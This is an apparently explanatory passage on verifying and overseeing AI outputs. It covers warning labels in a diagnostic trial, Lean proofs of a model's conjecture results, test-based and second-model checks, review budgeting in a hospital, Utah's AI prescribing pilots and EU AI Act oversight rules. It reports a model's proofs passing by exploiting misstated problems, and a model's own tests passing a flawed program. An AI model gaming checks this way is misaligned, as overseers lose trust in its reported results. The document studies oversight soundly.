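The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial in Pakistan, planted errors lowered a similar score by 14 points, so the warnings may recover about half of such a loss. That comparison is rough because the earlier trial used a different model and measured the loss against error-free advice. The interval is also wide, so the benefit could be barely noticeable or very large.

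The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the ratings look better than they would be in practice. Models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher inserted more easily than one they tend to make themselves. And because half the recommendations were wrong, a red light was far more likely to be correct than it would be if errors were rare.

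### Checks by machine

Lean is a language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a missing step.

Khaitan and colleagues measured how much a GPT-5.6 model overestimated its chances of solving open conjectures, and they had 13 results checked this way. The files contain about 13,000 lines, have no placeholders for missing steps, and use only the three standard axioms of Lean's main mathematical library. But that library lacks some of the geometry the conjectures need, so for the harder results the researchers added certain facts as assumptions. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from these assumptions, but it does not check whether the assumptions are true.

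Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. The two "solutions" that the researchers left out of the model's success rate were correct answers to misstated questions.

The first involved an equation with an adjustable exponent, a. The conjecture was that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions could solve the equation for every a outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. But when a is 0, one part of the equation is a quantity raised to the power 0, which is always 1, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0, which every function satisfies. The model's counterexample was a function containing x⁴, which is not quadratic. Lean correctly accepted it, but it gave no information about the values of a that mathematicians cared about.

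The other conjecture concerned generalised surfaces that can have several layers. The original problem requires each layer to count a whole number of times, but the version given to the model left this out. The model built a counterexample from infinitely many flat layers with tiny fractional weights, and Lean accepted that proof as well.

Khaitan and colleagues had also used language models to look for mismatched statements. One model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical English, and another compared the translation with the source. This check caught real mistakes in two drafts, including a missing condition in the theorem about layered surfaces. But it passed all 13 final versions, including the two that exploited badly stated questions, probably because the formal statements matched written statements that were themselves faulty. Someone had to know what the original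 problem was for to find the fault.

Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It will pass a test on any year from 1901 to 2099 but give the wrong answer for 2100. Random testing can miss rare errors too. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, 100 random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the error. If a model misreads a request and writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass them all. A person can avoid this problem by writing down the expected results before seeing the program.

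| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The statement or assumptions may not match what someone meant |
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs may fail, or the expected results may be wrong |
| Second model | Another model found no problem | Both models may make the same mistake |

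A second model is the most flexible of these checks, since it can review a legal argument or a diagnosis as well as a program. It is also the least reliable, because different models often make the same errors. Disagreement between the models is therefore more informative than agreement, and it makes sense to send disagreements to a person. The check is more independent if the second model answers the question without seeing the first answer, and it improves further if the second model has evidence that the first lacked. For example, a model that can run the program or open the court record can catch errors that rereading the text would miss.

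### Where to spend limited review

Few organisations can check every output thoroughly. Under the expected-loss rule, reviewers would start where a check is likely to prevent the most harm, based on the chance of an error, how serious it would be and the reviewer's chance of catching it. A hospital with 1,000 AI answers and time to review 100, for example, would use these three factors to choose which 100 to check.

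| Type of answer | Number | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 100 | 2% | 50 | 1.00 |
| Doubtful facts | 300 | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Routine wording | 600 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |

If the hospital reviewed the least certain answers, it would check the doubtful facts and prevent a loss of 40, assuming the reviewer catches every error. Reviewing the drug doses would prevent a loss of 100, even though those answers are the most reliable. Chow's rule in its simplest form would still select the doubtful facts, because it treats all errors as equally serious. The best choice also depends on the reviewer's skill. Someone who catches only 30% of dose errors but 90% of factual ones would prevent a loss of 30 by checking doses and 36 by checking facts. In that case, the hospital should probably find a pharmacist to check the doses.

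These calculations rely on estimated error rates, which may be wrong. A hospital should reserve some reviews for answers chosen at random, including those the system is most confident about. A random sample could reveal, for instance, that "routine wording" is wrong 15% of the time, not 5%. The estimate will be imprecise if the sample is small. Two errors in 100 randomly chosen answers are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and the true rate could be higher still if reviewers miss errors.

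Random sampling is good for measuring an error rate but poor for catching individual errors. If a legal brief has 30 citations and three are fake, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the fakes. Since a single fake citation can lead to a fine, the lawyer needs to check all 30.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines these methods. The company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI prescribes only topical treatments, and staff handle cases that need anything else.

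ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a clinician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

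Delayed review is suitable when an error can be corrected before it does much harm. A doctor who discovers after a few days that an acne cream is unsuitable can usually still change it in time, but the same delay could be fatal with a drug that can stop someone's heart.

The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%, but a treatment that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of harming none of them. Anchoring could also make the agreement target easier to meet, because the doctors review a prescription that the AI has already written. Asking some of them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would give a better test.

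The company's chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The pilot accepts only adults, but he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. That change would be a distribution shift, so a good record with adults would justify starting the stages again with teenagers, but not skipping them.

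Utah's other AI prescribing pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, partly achieves this. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10% of later ones, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately prevents a good record on allergy tablets from hiding errors with blood thinners. If 250 renewals contain no errors, and the doctors would have noticed any, the true error rate for that class is probably below 1.2%.

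In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

A doctor who carefully reads one prescription in ten may find more errors than one who hurries through all of them. But occasional review can be slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose a software update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong, and the AI issues 1,000 a month. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors. If the doctor notices only half the errors in the sample, the chance of finding at least one that month falls to 40%. Reviewing more cases after each update would help, as would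 the pilot's rule that a doctor reviews every side effect.

### What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

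None of this applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments mostly just delay the rules, which she thinks require too much of high-risk systems.

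Other critics worry that oversight rules protect companies more than the public. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect its passengers, for a human operator who can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green has argued that people often cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, so the policies can make flawed government algorithms seem acceptable while shifting responsibility away from the agencies and suppliers behind them.

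Reviewers can approve wrong decisions without being careless. Suppose an official reviews 200 decisions a day, with two minutes for each, the system is wrong in 5% of them, and the official misses 60% of its errors. The official then approves six wrong decisions a day. Article 14 partly addresses the problem by giving developers duties of their own, and Articles 14 and 26 together cover the reviewer's ability and authority. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum share of errors that reviewers may miss. An organisation could measure that share by slipping cases with known errors into the queue, then give reviewers more time or fewer cases if they missed too many.

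Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on what they could have done. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had the court's questions, time to answer them and the authority to withdraw their brief, so the judge had good reason to hold them responsible. There is less reason to blame an official who had two minutes, no independent evidence and no power to reverse the decision, even if the official signed it.
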